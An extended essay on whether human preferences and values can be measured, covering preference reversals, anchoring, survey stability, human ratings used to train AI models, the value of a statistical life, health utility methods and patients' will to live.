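Some sceptics think there is often no fact about whether a behaviour reflects a mistake or a goal. They illustrate this with a story in which a psychology class trained its professor, who paced while he lectured, by looking interested when he moved to the left and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of term he gave the whole lecture from the front left corner, without having noticed the change. One could say that he had a bias towards the left or a preference for attentive students. If he still stood there the next term, one could also say that the preference had turned into a bias.

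An experiment could partly show why a lecturer stands on the left side of the room. If his students began to look interested when he moved to the right, and he gradually moved there, his position depended on their attention. If he stayed on the left while they looked bored, it was a habit. But the experiment wouldn't show whether a preference he never noticed should count as one of his values.

The sceptics also argue that our judgements about such cases follow no consistent rule. We don't think people who use contraception are making a mistake about sex, although sex evolved because it led to children. This suggests that what people enjoy counts as a value, whatever purpose the enjoyment evolved to serve. By the same rule, a craving for sugar that ruins someone's health is a genuine value. So is a fear of snakes in a world where all the snakes are harmless robots, though most people would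 call that fear a mistake.

A better rule for these cases is that an impulse counts as a value if the person endorses it after thinking about it with the relevant facts. Most people who use contraception are glad of it on reflection, while many people who crave sugar wish they didn't, and someone who learned that the snakes were harmless would probably want to lose the fear. This rule makes the line between bias and preference partly a matter of fact, because we can ask people what they endorse, or give them the facts and see. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's assessments of their own values change with the order of the questions, so an investigator still has to judge which of their reflections count.

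Gorman and Armstrong show why it matters how someone separates preferences from irrationalities. They simulated systems that recommend videos to users who could always do something else, worth 0 to them. One system used both the users' preferences and their irrationalities to recommend whatever they were most likely to finish. Users finished about 77 per cent of its videos, but each recommendation left them 2.4 units worse off on average. Another system recommended what best fitted their preferences. Users finished only about 46 per cent of its videos, but each recommendation left them about 3 units better off on average.

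We can't learn from the simulation how to separate preferences from irrationalities, because Gorman and Armstrong decided themselves which was which. They counted genre, story and characters as matters of preference, and cliffhangers and list formats as exploiting irrationality. Someone who counted a love of cliffhangers as a preference would give different figures for the same videos.

### What would settle it

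More records of behaviour can't overturn the theorem, but researchers could find out how much it matters in practice. They could first study the mistakes people make when their goal isn't in dispute, such as winning a chess game or earning money for correct sums. They could then assume that people make similar mistakes elsewhere, infer people's values from their behaviour, and test those inferences against evidence the researchers hadn't used.

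One test is whether Maria would pay to eat in a canteen that doesn't serve cake. Suppose she gives in to temptation, and salad is worth 1 to her and cake 0. With both on offer, she takes salad 27 per cent of the time, so lunch is worth 0.27 on average. Without the cake, lunch is worth 1, so if she decides calmly she should pay to have the cake removed, whereas someone who simply likes cake should pay to keep it. A stubborn observer could still say that Maria likes cake but also likes menus without it. But if several such tests and evidence from her brain all indicated that she values salad more, the observer would have to invent another preference to explain each result.

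If research groups started with different assumptions about human error and still reached similar conclusions about what people value, those assumptions would look like ordinary scientific hypotheses. But if people agreed on every fact about Maria, including how her brain works, and still disagreed about whether her craving for cake was one of her values, no further measurement could settle the disagreement. Investigators would then have to state which rule they were using, such as counting only what she endorsed the next morning.

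## Whether people have stable preferences to measure

A rule that counts only what Maria endorses the next morning is useful only if she would endorse much the same things on other mornings. If her answer depends on how well she slept, or on whether the question mentions cake or calories, an investigator who records it learns more about how she slept or how the question was worded than about her preferences. Many psychologists think this happens often, because people frequently have no preference ready when asked and construct one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.

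A stable preference should pass four tests. Maria should give the same answer a few weeks later, unless something has changed her mind. She should also give the same answer when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Different instruments, such as a questionnaire and a choice task, should lead to the same conclusion about her. Finally, her answer should help to predict what she does. An answer that fails a test may still come from a real preference, because a bad instrument can measure even a definite preference poorly. Researchers therefore have to work out whether a person has no preference or has one that is hard to measure.

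### Answers without opinions

Interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found that on a typical question only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, ten in twenty would have done so. He concluded that many respondents had no opinion and gave an answer anyway. People may do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

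Suppose everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers at random, and let r be the share with an opinion. The share who take the same side twice is then

r + (1 − r)/2.

Suppose 65% of people give the same answer in two interviews, and those without an opinion pick one of two sides at random each time. Then only 30% have a stable opinion, and the other 70% have no opinion to measure. Converse tested a similar model against a third interview. The model implies that anyone who changed sides between 1956 and 1958 was answering at random, so their 1958 answer should not predict their 1960 answer. This held closely for a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, but less well for other questions.

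The political scientist Christopher Achen gave a different explanation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975). He thought most people had fairly stable views, which vague questions measured badly. One way to decide between the two explanations is to average many questions on the same topic. If people have a view, the errors tend to cancel, but an average of random answers is still random. When any two of the questions correlate at ρ, the average of k questions has a reliability of

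kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If answers to different questions have a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, averaging ten questions gives a reliability of 0.81, but adding questions doesn't help if ρ is 0. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged survey questions this way and found that Americans' positions on broad issues were far more stable than single answers suggest. This supports Achen on broad topics such as economic policy. It doesn't show that people had a specific view about public housing, because someone could work out a new answer each time from a general distrust of government.

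### Preferences that reverse

People can also give firm answers to each of two questions and contradict themselves between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets such as this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
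| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask at least as much for it as for the long shot. But 127 of the 173 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They had described their preferences as just as strong in these cases as in the others, so they weren't indifferent between the bets.

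In Lichtenstein and Slovic's second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet. In the third, 14 students made each choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers and an invitation to reconsider, and then played for real money. They named selling prices under a rule that rewarded honesty. A roulette wheel generated an offer, and the student sold the bet for that amount if it at least matched his price. A student who asked $6 for a bet worth $4 to him would gain nothing by overstating its value and would lose the chance to sell it for $5.

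| Experiment | Money | Reversals after choosing the safe bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, 173 students | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, 66 students | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, 14 students | Real | 56% | 11% |

If the students had simply been careless, they should have reversed about as often in both directions. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards, usually by too little, whereas a choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, students more often priced the long shot above the safe bet when the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, but the relative size of the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose. Their choices depended on how much they could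 lose.

In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed explanations that would leave economic theory intact, including weak incentives, confusion and experimenters who were psychologists, and designed their own experiments to rule these out, but the reversals remained. Subjects who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the other bet a little over half the time when the money was imaginary, and about 70 per cent of the time when it was real. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among casino customers in Las Vegas.

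The students may still have had preferences between the bets, and the distortion may lie mainly in the prices. In the first experiment, they asked on average $3.56 more for a long shot than its average payout, and 7 cents less for a safe bet. A student who asked that much because he loved long shots should also have chosen them. An economist who understands this bias can correct for it, much as a physicist can correct a thermometer that reads too high. But it would be wrong to treat either the choice or the price alone as the preference.

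### Prices tied to arbitrary numbers

The social security number experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars, said whether they would pay it for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

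Nearly all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball, whatever their digits. So they had a stable ranking of the two products, which is all a utility function has to record, but no stable idea of what either was worth in dollars. An economist could therefore use their answers to rank the products, but not to find the price of a keyboard.

Later experiments have generally found weaker effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found that arbitrary numbers had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods and lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an annoying noise, and got a smaller effect that could have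 been due to chance. A review of the experiments, *Anchoring in Economics* (2021), still found a moderate effect overall. Arbitrary numbers therefore seem to change the prices people name, but probably much less than the keyboard figures suggest, and least for goods whose usual price people know.

### When questionnaires are steadier than choices

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Studies of risk give reason to doubt this view. For *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of their willingness to take risks. Some were questionnaires, some asked how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling, and some were tasks in which people chose between lotteries or played risky games. After six months, 109 of the participants repeated the measures.

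The questionnaire scores were much more stable than the choices. The questionnaires and the reports of risky habits also shared a common factor, a general willingness to take risks, and people's scores on it correlated at about 0.85 over the six months. The choice tasks correlated only weakly with this factor and with one another. *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (Andreas Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) compared six of the tasks in the same group and found that a person could look cautious in one and adventurous in another.

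Random error explains some of the disagreement between tasks. If two tasks have reliabilities a and b, the correlation between them should be at most about √(ab), even if they measure the same thing. Two tasks with reliabilities of 0.5 could correlate at up to 0.5. If they correlate at only 0.1, the correlation without the error would be about 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2, so they must also be measuring largely different things. Consistency over 25 rounds of one task, as in the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues, doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that a person treats similar gambles similarly in one session.

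A defender of behavioural data could reply that the comparison is unfair. A person who says she generally avoids risks is summarising years of driving, investing and choosing jobs, while a lottery task records a few minutes of decisions about small sums. On this reading, her answer is stable because it draws on far more behaviour than a laboratory can observe. But it could also be stable because she has a fixed picture of herself, accurate or not.

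Prediction should help to separate these explanations. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues (2011) found in *Individual Risk Attitudes* that Germans' answers to a single question about willingness to take risks were related to whether they owned shares, worked for themselves or smoked. That favours the questionnaire, though people reported these outcomes themselves. Records of later behaviour, such as accidents or share purchases, would be more convincing. Until then, researchers have good reason to reject the idea that a choice is always better evidence than an answer, but less reason to trust every answer.

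### Values in questionnaires and blogs

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used questionnaires about values. Respondents rate how important they find ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and achievement, or how much they resemble someone who holds them. When people answer again after some weeks, their new scores usually correlate with their earlier ones at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. These correlations are respectable, and higher than those for most choice tasks that measure risk preferences.

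Comparing countries is harder. In *Bringing Values Back In*, Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) examined a short version of the questionnaire in 20 European countries. They had to merge some neighbouring values, reducing the ten to seven. A difference of one point then meant about the same thing in each country, but the same score could reflect different levels of a value in different countries. A researcher can use such scores to test whether people who value security more vote differently within Spain, and whether the pattern is the same in Sweden, but not to conclude that Spaniards value security more than Swedes do.

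Some researchers hope to avoid questionnaires by measuring values from what people write. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied language models to 791 blogs. One model broke each blog into short statements of the writer's outlook, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. Another judged whether each statement supported or opposed a given value, and the writer's score for that value was the average of these judgments. An older method counts words from a list for each value. It scores a writer as valuing power when she mentions picking up money in the street, and misses the ambition in her delight at a teacher's praise.

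Ye and colleagues found that 86.6 per cent of nearly 49,000 judgements agreed with the blogger's overall score, and they take this as evidence of stability. But the overall score is an average of those same judgements. If 87 per cent of every blogger's statements about benevolence supported it, agreement would be just as high even though the bloggers didn't differ at all. A better test would score each blogger's posts from two different years separately and check whether the same people scored high both times.

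The comparison with word counts is weak evidence that the newer method works. The two methods' scores for each of four broad groups of values correlated at between 0.04 and 0.09. With 791 blogs, chance alone often produces correlations of up to about 0.07. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations are weak and point out that most have the expected sign. They may also be right that the older method is the faulty one, but then agreement with it would not validate the newer one. They tested prediction by checking whether men and women differed in the ways earlier research found, which does not show that the method can predict what a particular blogger will do.

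### Ratings that train AI models

The same doubts apply to the ratings that companies use to train language models. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from 75 countries scored language models' answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one person gave identical answers from the same model to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points.

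| Type | What the rater does | An example of one person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Gives a number without having a preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Builds a judgement from whatever stands out at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read carefully | 47 and 1 for an answer that only repeated the question | 4 |
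| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, perhaps an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 1 |

Developers need to distinguish these four types because each should be handled differently. They should discard non-attitudes, ask about constructed preferences more carefully, fix the instrument that produces artifacts, and train on genuine preferences.

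The counts are less informative than they look. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only inconsistent ratings, so 25 in 44 is not an estimate of the share of all ratings that are non-attitudes. They also classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. Once they had judged that nobody could care about a greeting, they were bound to classify inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. PRISM's participants also often scored several models' answers side by side, so someone might reasonably give a plain "Hi there" a low score beside a charming reply and a high one beside a rude reply, just as Sen's guest takes a different apple depending on what else is in the bowl.

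In a broader count that included near-identical prompts, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings by the same person (20 per cent) differed by at least 15 points. But in more than half of those 136 pairs, the answers being rated weren't identical, so some of the differences in rating may have been justified.

### How wording affects judgements of harm

To study the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for an AI model from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. A person's ratings of the two prompts in an equivalent pair were within 15 points of each other 71 per cent of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request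 for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms.

Only 5 per cent of people changed their rating by more than 30 points between a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 22 per cent did between a pair about finding weaknesses in software. One question in the software pair asked how a researcher would find the weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other asked for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues elsewhere treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason to rate a prompt lower, so a rater could fairly say the two were not equivalent. Even so, people rated them almost the same on average.

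### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

The best-known result of the study is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and shifted the average rating by about 13 points. To obtain it, Ghafouri and colleagues first grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or harm to children. For each person and theme they calculated

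inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected in random sets of her ratings.

A value near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings in general. Most people scored below 1, so their ratings were at least somewhat more consistent within a theme than in general.

This ratio doesn't measure whether someone would give the same rating again. Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from innocent to appalling, and a careful rater gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. If her other ratings are equally spread out, her ratio is 1, and she appears to have answered at random, even if she would give the same ratings next week. This is a serious problem here because Li and colleagues deliberately created versions of each prompt at many levels of harm.

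People in the more consistent half rated prompts 13.19 points higher on average than people in the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this gap as a shift caused by filtering. But since everyone rated the same prompts, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

To count flipped verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five raters and treated a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Panels of consistent raters reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters did so on 11. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may well combine the two. If so, removing the inconsistent raters alone would have flipped about 11 per cent. They had also filled the dataset with borderline cases, where a small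 change easily tips the majority, so the proportion would probably be lower in ordinary data.

Even the lower figures matter to a developer who relies on five raters per prompt. If less consistent people also tend to be more permissive, adding more of them won't make the errors cancel. But consistency alone doesn't make the stricter raters' verdicts more accurate. A developer also couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, because age, education, politics and other recorded traits hardly predicted inconsistency.

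Ghafouri and colleagues are more cautious in their detailed discussion than in their summary. They say that one researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, that seven pairs are too few to generalise from, and that other researchers might classify the borderline cases differently. They don't know whether filtering would improve a trained model, and they don't want developers to abandon human feedback. They also accept that if someone chooses one answer over another in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to train a model on this as a weak preference.

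Ghafouri and colleagues consider these harm ratings unstable, but Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted the same ratings better when adapted to the individual rater. This is some evidence of stable preferences, because adapting to individuals wouldn't help if the ratings were only noise. However, part of the improvement might come from learning that some people give everything high ratings, which is a stable habit rather than a value.

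### One word for several wishes

People may have consistent preferences that differ from what researchers think they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, appearing in 49 per cent of the answers, and no other value appeared in more than 23 per cent.

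Most of these people asked only for facts or accuracy. Those who explained what they meant wanted different things. Some wanted the model to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, while others wanted it to rely on experts and reputable sources. A smaller group asked for claims that had passed peer review or fact-checking. Others wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular, and objected to "political correctness". When most experts agree on a question but a vocal minority doesn't, an answer that satisfies one of these people may seem like a lie to another.

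A retest wouldn't detect this, because someone who means "what the experts say" will probably mean it again next month. Researchers could detect it by asking people to explain the word or to judge answers that are truthful in one sense and not in another, but sorting the explanations still takes judgement. Two people who independently coded a tenth of the answers for all the values reached only moderate agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.49). Participants also wrote only a few sentences, so a person who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

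The participants' choices were no better guide. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found twelve answers that made factual claims. Nine of those answers contained at least one error, and in two cases the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Those users probably hadn't noticed the mistakes, so their choices don't show that they cared little about truth. But a model trained on those choices would still learn to make such mistakes.

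### Which preferences pass

Preferences seem to be most stable when they are broad or when the options clearly differ. People's general willingness to take risks stays stable for months, as does the importance they give to basic values compared with other people in their country. Most people can also reliably say which of two products they would rather have, or which of two answers is better when one is plainly worse. Researchers have good reason to treat these preferences as data, though they know less about how well the preferences predict behaviour.

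Measurements of exact amounts are much less reliable. The price people put on an unfamiliar product, the score out of 100 they give a greeting, and the average importance of security in Spain compared with Sweden all depend heavily on how they are measured. In many such cases, people may have a ranking but no number in mind, in which case a better instrument would not find one. A single answer about a policy someone has never considered is also weak evidence of their preferences, although the average of many such answers may reveal a general outlook.

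The hardest cases are judgements about contested matters, such as whether an AI model's answer is harmful or politically fair. To test whether these judgements reflect settled preferences, researchers could ask the same people to rate the same answers several times over some weeks, varying the wording and the alternatives shown, and letting them say they have no opinion. People without a preference should often choose the no-opinion option, and their other ratings should vary without any pattern. People who construct their preferences when asked should change their ratings in predictable ways as the wording changes. Ratings that reflect settled preferences should stay stable across these changes and help predict choices that have consequences, such as which model people keep using.

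Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a $5,000 rating task would add $250 to the cost and expose the raters who answer at random. Testing the effect of wording takes more thought, because somebody has to decide which questions mean the same thing. Asking raters why they scored two requests differently would often help with that decision.

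## Self-preservation as a test case

If people have any settled preference, it is probably for staying alive. Nearly everyone steps back from a cliff edge, so people who think values are measurable often use self-preservation as their example. It is a good test of their claim because physiologists, economists and doctors have all measured something called self-preservation.

### Three constructs with one name

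A body keeps its oxygen, temperature and blood sugar within limits, which is purpose in the feedback sense. A person also avoids danger, for example by wearing a harness. She may also want to go on living, which is an attitude toward her own future.

Regulating the body, avoiding harm and wanting to live usually go together, but one can occur without another. A patient in a deep coma may regulate her blood sugar without avoiding anything. A man who plans to kill himself tonight will still snatch his hand from a hot stove. A woman whose kidneys have failed may want very much to live.

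*Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), by Justin Feinstein and colleagues, describes three women in whom a rare disease had destroyed the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. One of them, known as S.M., had shown no fear of snakes, spiders or horror films. Yet all three panicked when they inhaled air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. S.M. had lost much of her fear of outside dangers, but she could still panic at a change inside her own body.

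A measure of one construct therefore doesn't necessarily measure another. Economists have mostly studied the avoidance of danger, and doctors who care for the dying have studied the wish to go on living.

### Pay for risk

Economists put a price on danger by comparing jobs. The *value of a statistical life* is

extra pay ÷ extra risk of death.

Suppose roofers earn $900 a year more than similar workers on the ground and face an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of dying each year. The value of a statistical life is then $900 ÷ (1/10,000), or $9 million. Each year, 10,000 roofers together receive an extra $9 million, and on average one more of them dies.

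Surveys can produce the same kind of figure. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, which comes to $10 million. Both figures are scaled up from small risks, so neither is the price of anyone's life. Maria may accept $900 for a 1 in 10,000 risk, but she would hardly accept $9 million to die tomorrow. The US Coast Guard tells its economists that a value of $13.2 million means about $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000.

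The calculation uses the true risk, but workers respond to the risk they perceive. If the roofers think their added risk is only 1 in 20,000, the same $900 implies a value of $18 million. If they have never thought about the risk, the $900 must be payment for something else.

The workers also need real alternatives. In a town with one employer, a man may take a dangerous job for no extra pay, and the formula would then give zero as the value he puts on his life. The jobs must be comparable too. If $300 of the $900 compensates roofers for heat and broken bones, only $600 is left for the risk of death, and the value falls to $6 million. People who are terrified of heights also rarely become roofers, so the pay reflects the attitudes of those who mind least. Economists adjust statistically for such differences, but only for the ones they have recorded.

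### What governments use

Governments use these values to decide which safety rules are worth their cost. A rule that costs $100 million and prevents ten deaths would pass if each life is valued at $14 million, but fail at $8 million.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values a statistical life at $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million, the latest figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The two figures are close, but they aren't independent measurements. DOT started from $9.1 million for 2012 and HHS from $9.0 million for 2013, and both have since raised their figures in line with prices and incomes. HHS's $9.0 million was the midpoint of a range from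 $4.2 million to $13.7 million.

Other bodies use much lower figures. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis set its figure for 2022 at A$5.3 million, about US$3.7 million at that year's exchange rate. DOT's figure for the same year was $12.5 million, and the gap is far too large for differences in income to explain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends $8.5 million for the United States and $8.4 million for the European Union in 2022 dollars, and $2.7 million for the world as a whole (*Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis*).

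The figure for the world is low because the OECD scales the value in proportion to income. Robinson and Campbell-Lendrum likewise use income per head to estimate a value for each member state of the World Health Organization. This doesn't imply that poor people care less about living, since a farm worker with $2,000 a year can't spend $900 on a slightly safer tractor, however much he wants to live. The OECD accepts that countries acting together might prefer a single value for everyone, which is a judgement about fairness that they couldn't derive from wage studies.

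HHS also converts its $14.1 million figure into a value for one year of life. The result depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less later years count, even though the evidence about people's choices stays the same. A 40-year-old American can expect about 40.7 more years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, these are equivalent to 23.1 years now, and each is worth $14.1 million ÷ 23.1, or about $611,000. At 7 per cent, they are equivalent to only 13.7 years, and each is worth about $1,030,000.

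PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. CPSC (2026) withdrew this guidance in February, citing weaknesses in the evidence but also two concerns unrelated to what people value: the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits.

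EPA went further in January 2026 and stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision", according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The estimates are imprecise, and publishing a range would have avoided the false precision. As The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) points out, leaving these benefits out in effect values them at zero dollars, and almost no study supports that value.

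### Whether wages and surveys agree

In OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, economists combined 2,449 estimates from 156 studies published since 2009. Studies of what people do gave an average of $5.7 million, and surveys gave $5.1 million. The OECD regards this as a large degree of agreement between the two approaches. The picture changes when older studies are included and each approach is divided into its two main methods:

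| Method | What people do | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Wage studies | Accept more pay for a riskier job | $8.4 million |
| Choice experiments | Choose between imaginary packages of risk and cost | $6.5 million |
| Contingent valuation | Say what they would pay for a lower risk | $4.2 million |
| Consumer-market studies | Buy safety, for example in a car | $3.5 million |

The highest and lowest averages both come from real choices, so the agreement between choices and surveys seems largely due to averaging results that disagree.

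The OECD doesn't know why purchases give lower values than wages. One possible reason is that purchases tend to understate the value of safety and wages tend to overstate it. Someone who buys a $50 cycle helmet might have paid $200 for it, so $50 is the least the protection is worth to her. A roofer who accepts an extra $900 for the risk might have accepted $400, so $900 is the most he needed.

Reviews of single countries also disagree. A 2016 EPA review of American studies found higher values from wages than from surveys, while Ginbo and colleagues found in 2023 that Canadian surveys gave values about twice as high as studies of behaviour did. When a survey in China was repeated after 11 years, the value had risen 25-fold. Rising incomes could explain this only if the value grew roughly with the cube of income.

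Better surveys might narrow the gap. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk should pay nearly $200 to avoid twice the risk. If she offers only $120, the implied value drops from $10 million to $6 million, and she probably had no definite amount in mind. Surveys with a reported check for this problem average $6.0 million, against $3.7 million for the rest. Among studies of behaviour, those that use the official American census of fatal injuries at work average $5.3 million, against $9.9 million for the rest. It is encouraging that the two kinds of study are closer when they are better documented. But studies of behaviour that allow for non-fatal injuries average $7.6 million, against $6.1 million for those that don't. This is the opposite of what the roofing example would suggest, so the studies must differ in other ways too.

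### Studies that nobody publishes

Some studies find that workers in more dangerous jobs earn *less*, which implies a negative value of life. A researcher who gets this result will probably suspect a mistake and may not publish it. A researcher whose errors push the estimate up gets a large positive value and publishes it, so the published average is too high.

Statisticians look for this bias by comparing precise studies with imprecise ones. Without selection, the imprecise results should scatter on both sides of the precise ones. If they lie mostly on the high side, some low results are probably missing, and statisticians estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Doucouliagos and colleagues reduced the average from wage studies by 70 to 80 per cent using this method, and Masterman and Viscusi reduced the average from surveys by 90 per cent.

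Corrections of this size would change the estimates more than the choice between wages and surveys would. For illustration, applying them to the OECD's averages would cut the wage-based figure from $8.4 million to about $2 million and the survey-based figure from $5.1 million to about $0.5 million.

The OECD reports these corrections but doesn't adopt them. It objects that the method assumes a study's result is unrelated to its precision, and that many surveys rule out negative answers by design, so their absence doesn't show that anyone hid any. These are good reasons to doubt the exact size of the corrections. The OECD also notes that no official guidance recommends such an adjustment, but that doesn't make the uncorrected average more accurate.

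### Trading life for health

Health economists measure how people weigh length of life against its quality, on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is full health. Suppose Maria has arthritis. In the *time trade-off*, she imagines ten years with arthritis and says how many of them she would give up to be healthy for the rest. If she would give up two, her arthritis scores 8/10, or 0.8.

In the *standard gamble*, a woman with arthritis imagines a treatment that cures her with probability p and otherwise kills her at once. The interviewer varies p until she can't decide between the treatment and living with arthritis. If she can't decide when the chance of cure is 90 per cent, her arthritis scores 0.9.

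The standard gamble usually gives a higher score than the time trade-off for the same condition. The traditional explanation is that people care less about distant years. Suppose that for Maria, the first eight of ten healthy years hold 90 per cent of their total value. When she gives up the last two, she loses only a tenth of the value, so her arthritis should have scored 0.9 on the time trade-off, as it did on the gamble.

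Bleichrodt (2002) argues in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities* that this explanation is incomplete because people also depart from the standard theory of choice under risk. They tend to treat a 90 per cent chance as if it were lower, so they demand better odds before they gamble. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which makes them reluctant both to risk death and to give up years. They may also pay more attention to whatever the question asks them to adjust, so a question about years makes years seem more important.

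van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting Biases in Standard Gamble and Time Tradeoff Utilities*, used both methods with 45 healthy people for the same six states of rheumatoid arthritis. The gamble gave higher scores than the time trade-off at first, but lower ones after the correction that they considered best supported by theory. So even the direction of the difference depends on an account of how people make mistakes.

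The length of life in the question also affects people's answers. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, asked people in Britain about three states of osteoarthritis, using either ten years or the time they expected to live. The same states tended to score lower when the question used expected lifetime.

Neither method can measure a refusal to trade. Someone who thinks it wrong to risk her life for comfort will turn down every gamble and give up no time, so her arthritis will score 1, as if it didn't bother her at all.

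### Asking people whether they want to live

Researchers can also ask people directly how much they want to live, without posing a trade. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to mark their will to live on a 100-millimetre line twice a day. For most patients the typical change was small, with a median under 10 millimetres whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours and 68 over 30 days.

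Chochinov and colleagues conclude that the will to live fluctuates substantially. But the largest of many changes would be big even if only the marking varied. Suppose a patient's will to live is constant, but her marks vary around the right point with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. Two marks will typically differ by just under 10 millimetres, and the largest of 40 such differences will usually be over 30. So the 12-hour figures could be mostly marking error. The 68-millimetre figure for 30 days is harder to explain by marking error, and probably reflects real changes in at least some patients.

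More recent work also finds that most patients are fairly steady. Julião, Antunes and colleagues (2025), in *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases*, asked 107 patients in Portugal and Spain for a daily rating over 30 days and fitted a straight line to each patient's answers:

| Pattern | Share of patients |
|---|---|
| Steady and high | 54% |
| Steady and moderate | 17% |
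| Steady and low | 4% |
| Declining | 22% |
| Growing | 3% |

A straight line does not show ups and downs, so a patient who swung between despair and hope every few days could still count as steady. The steady groups also include patients who changed by almost three points out of ten over the month.

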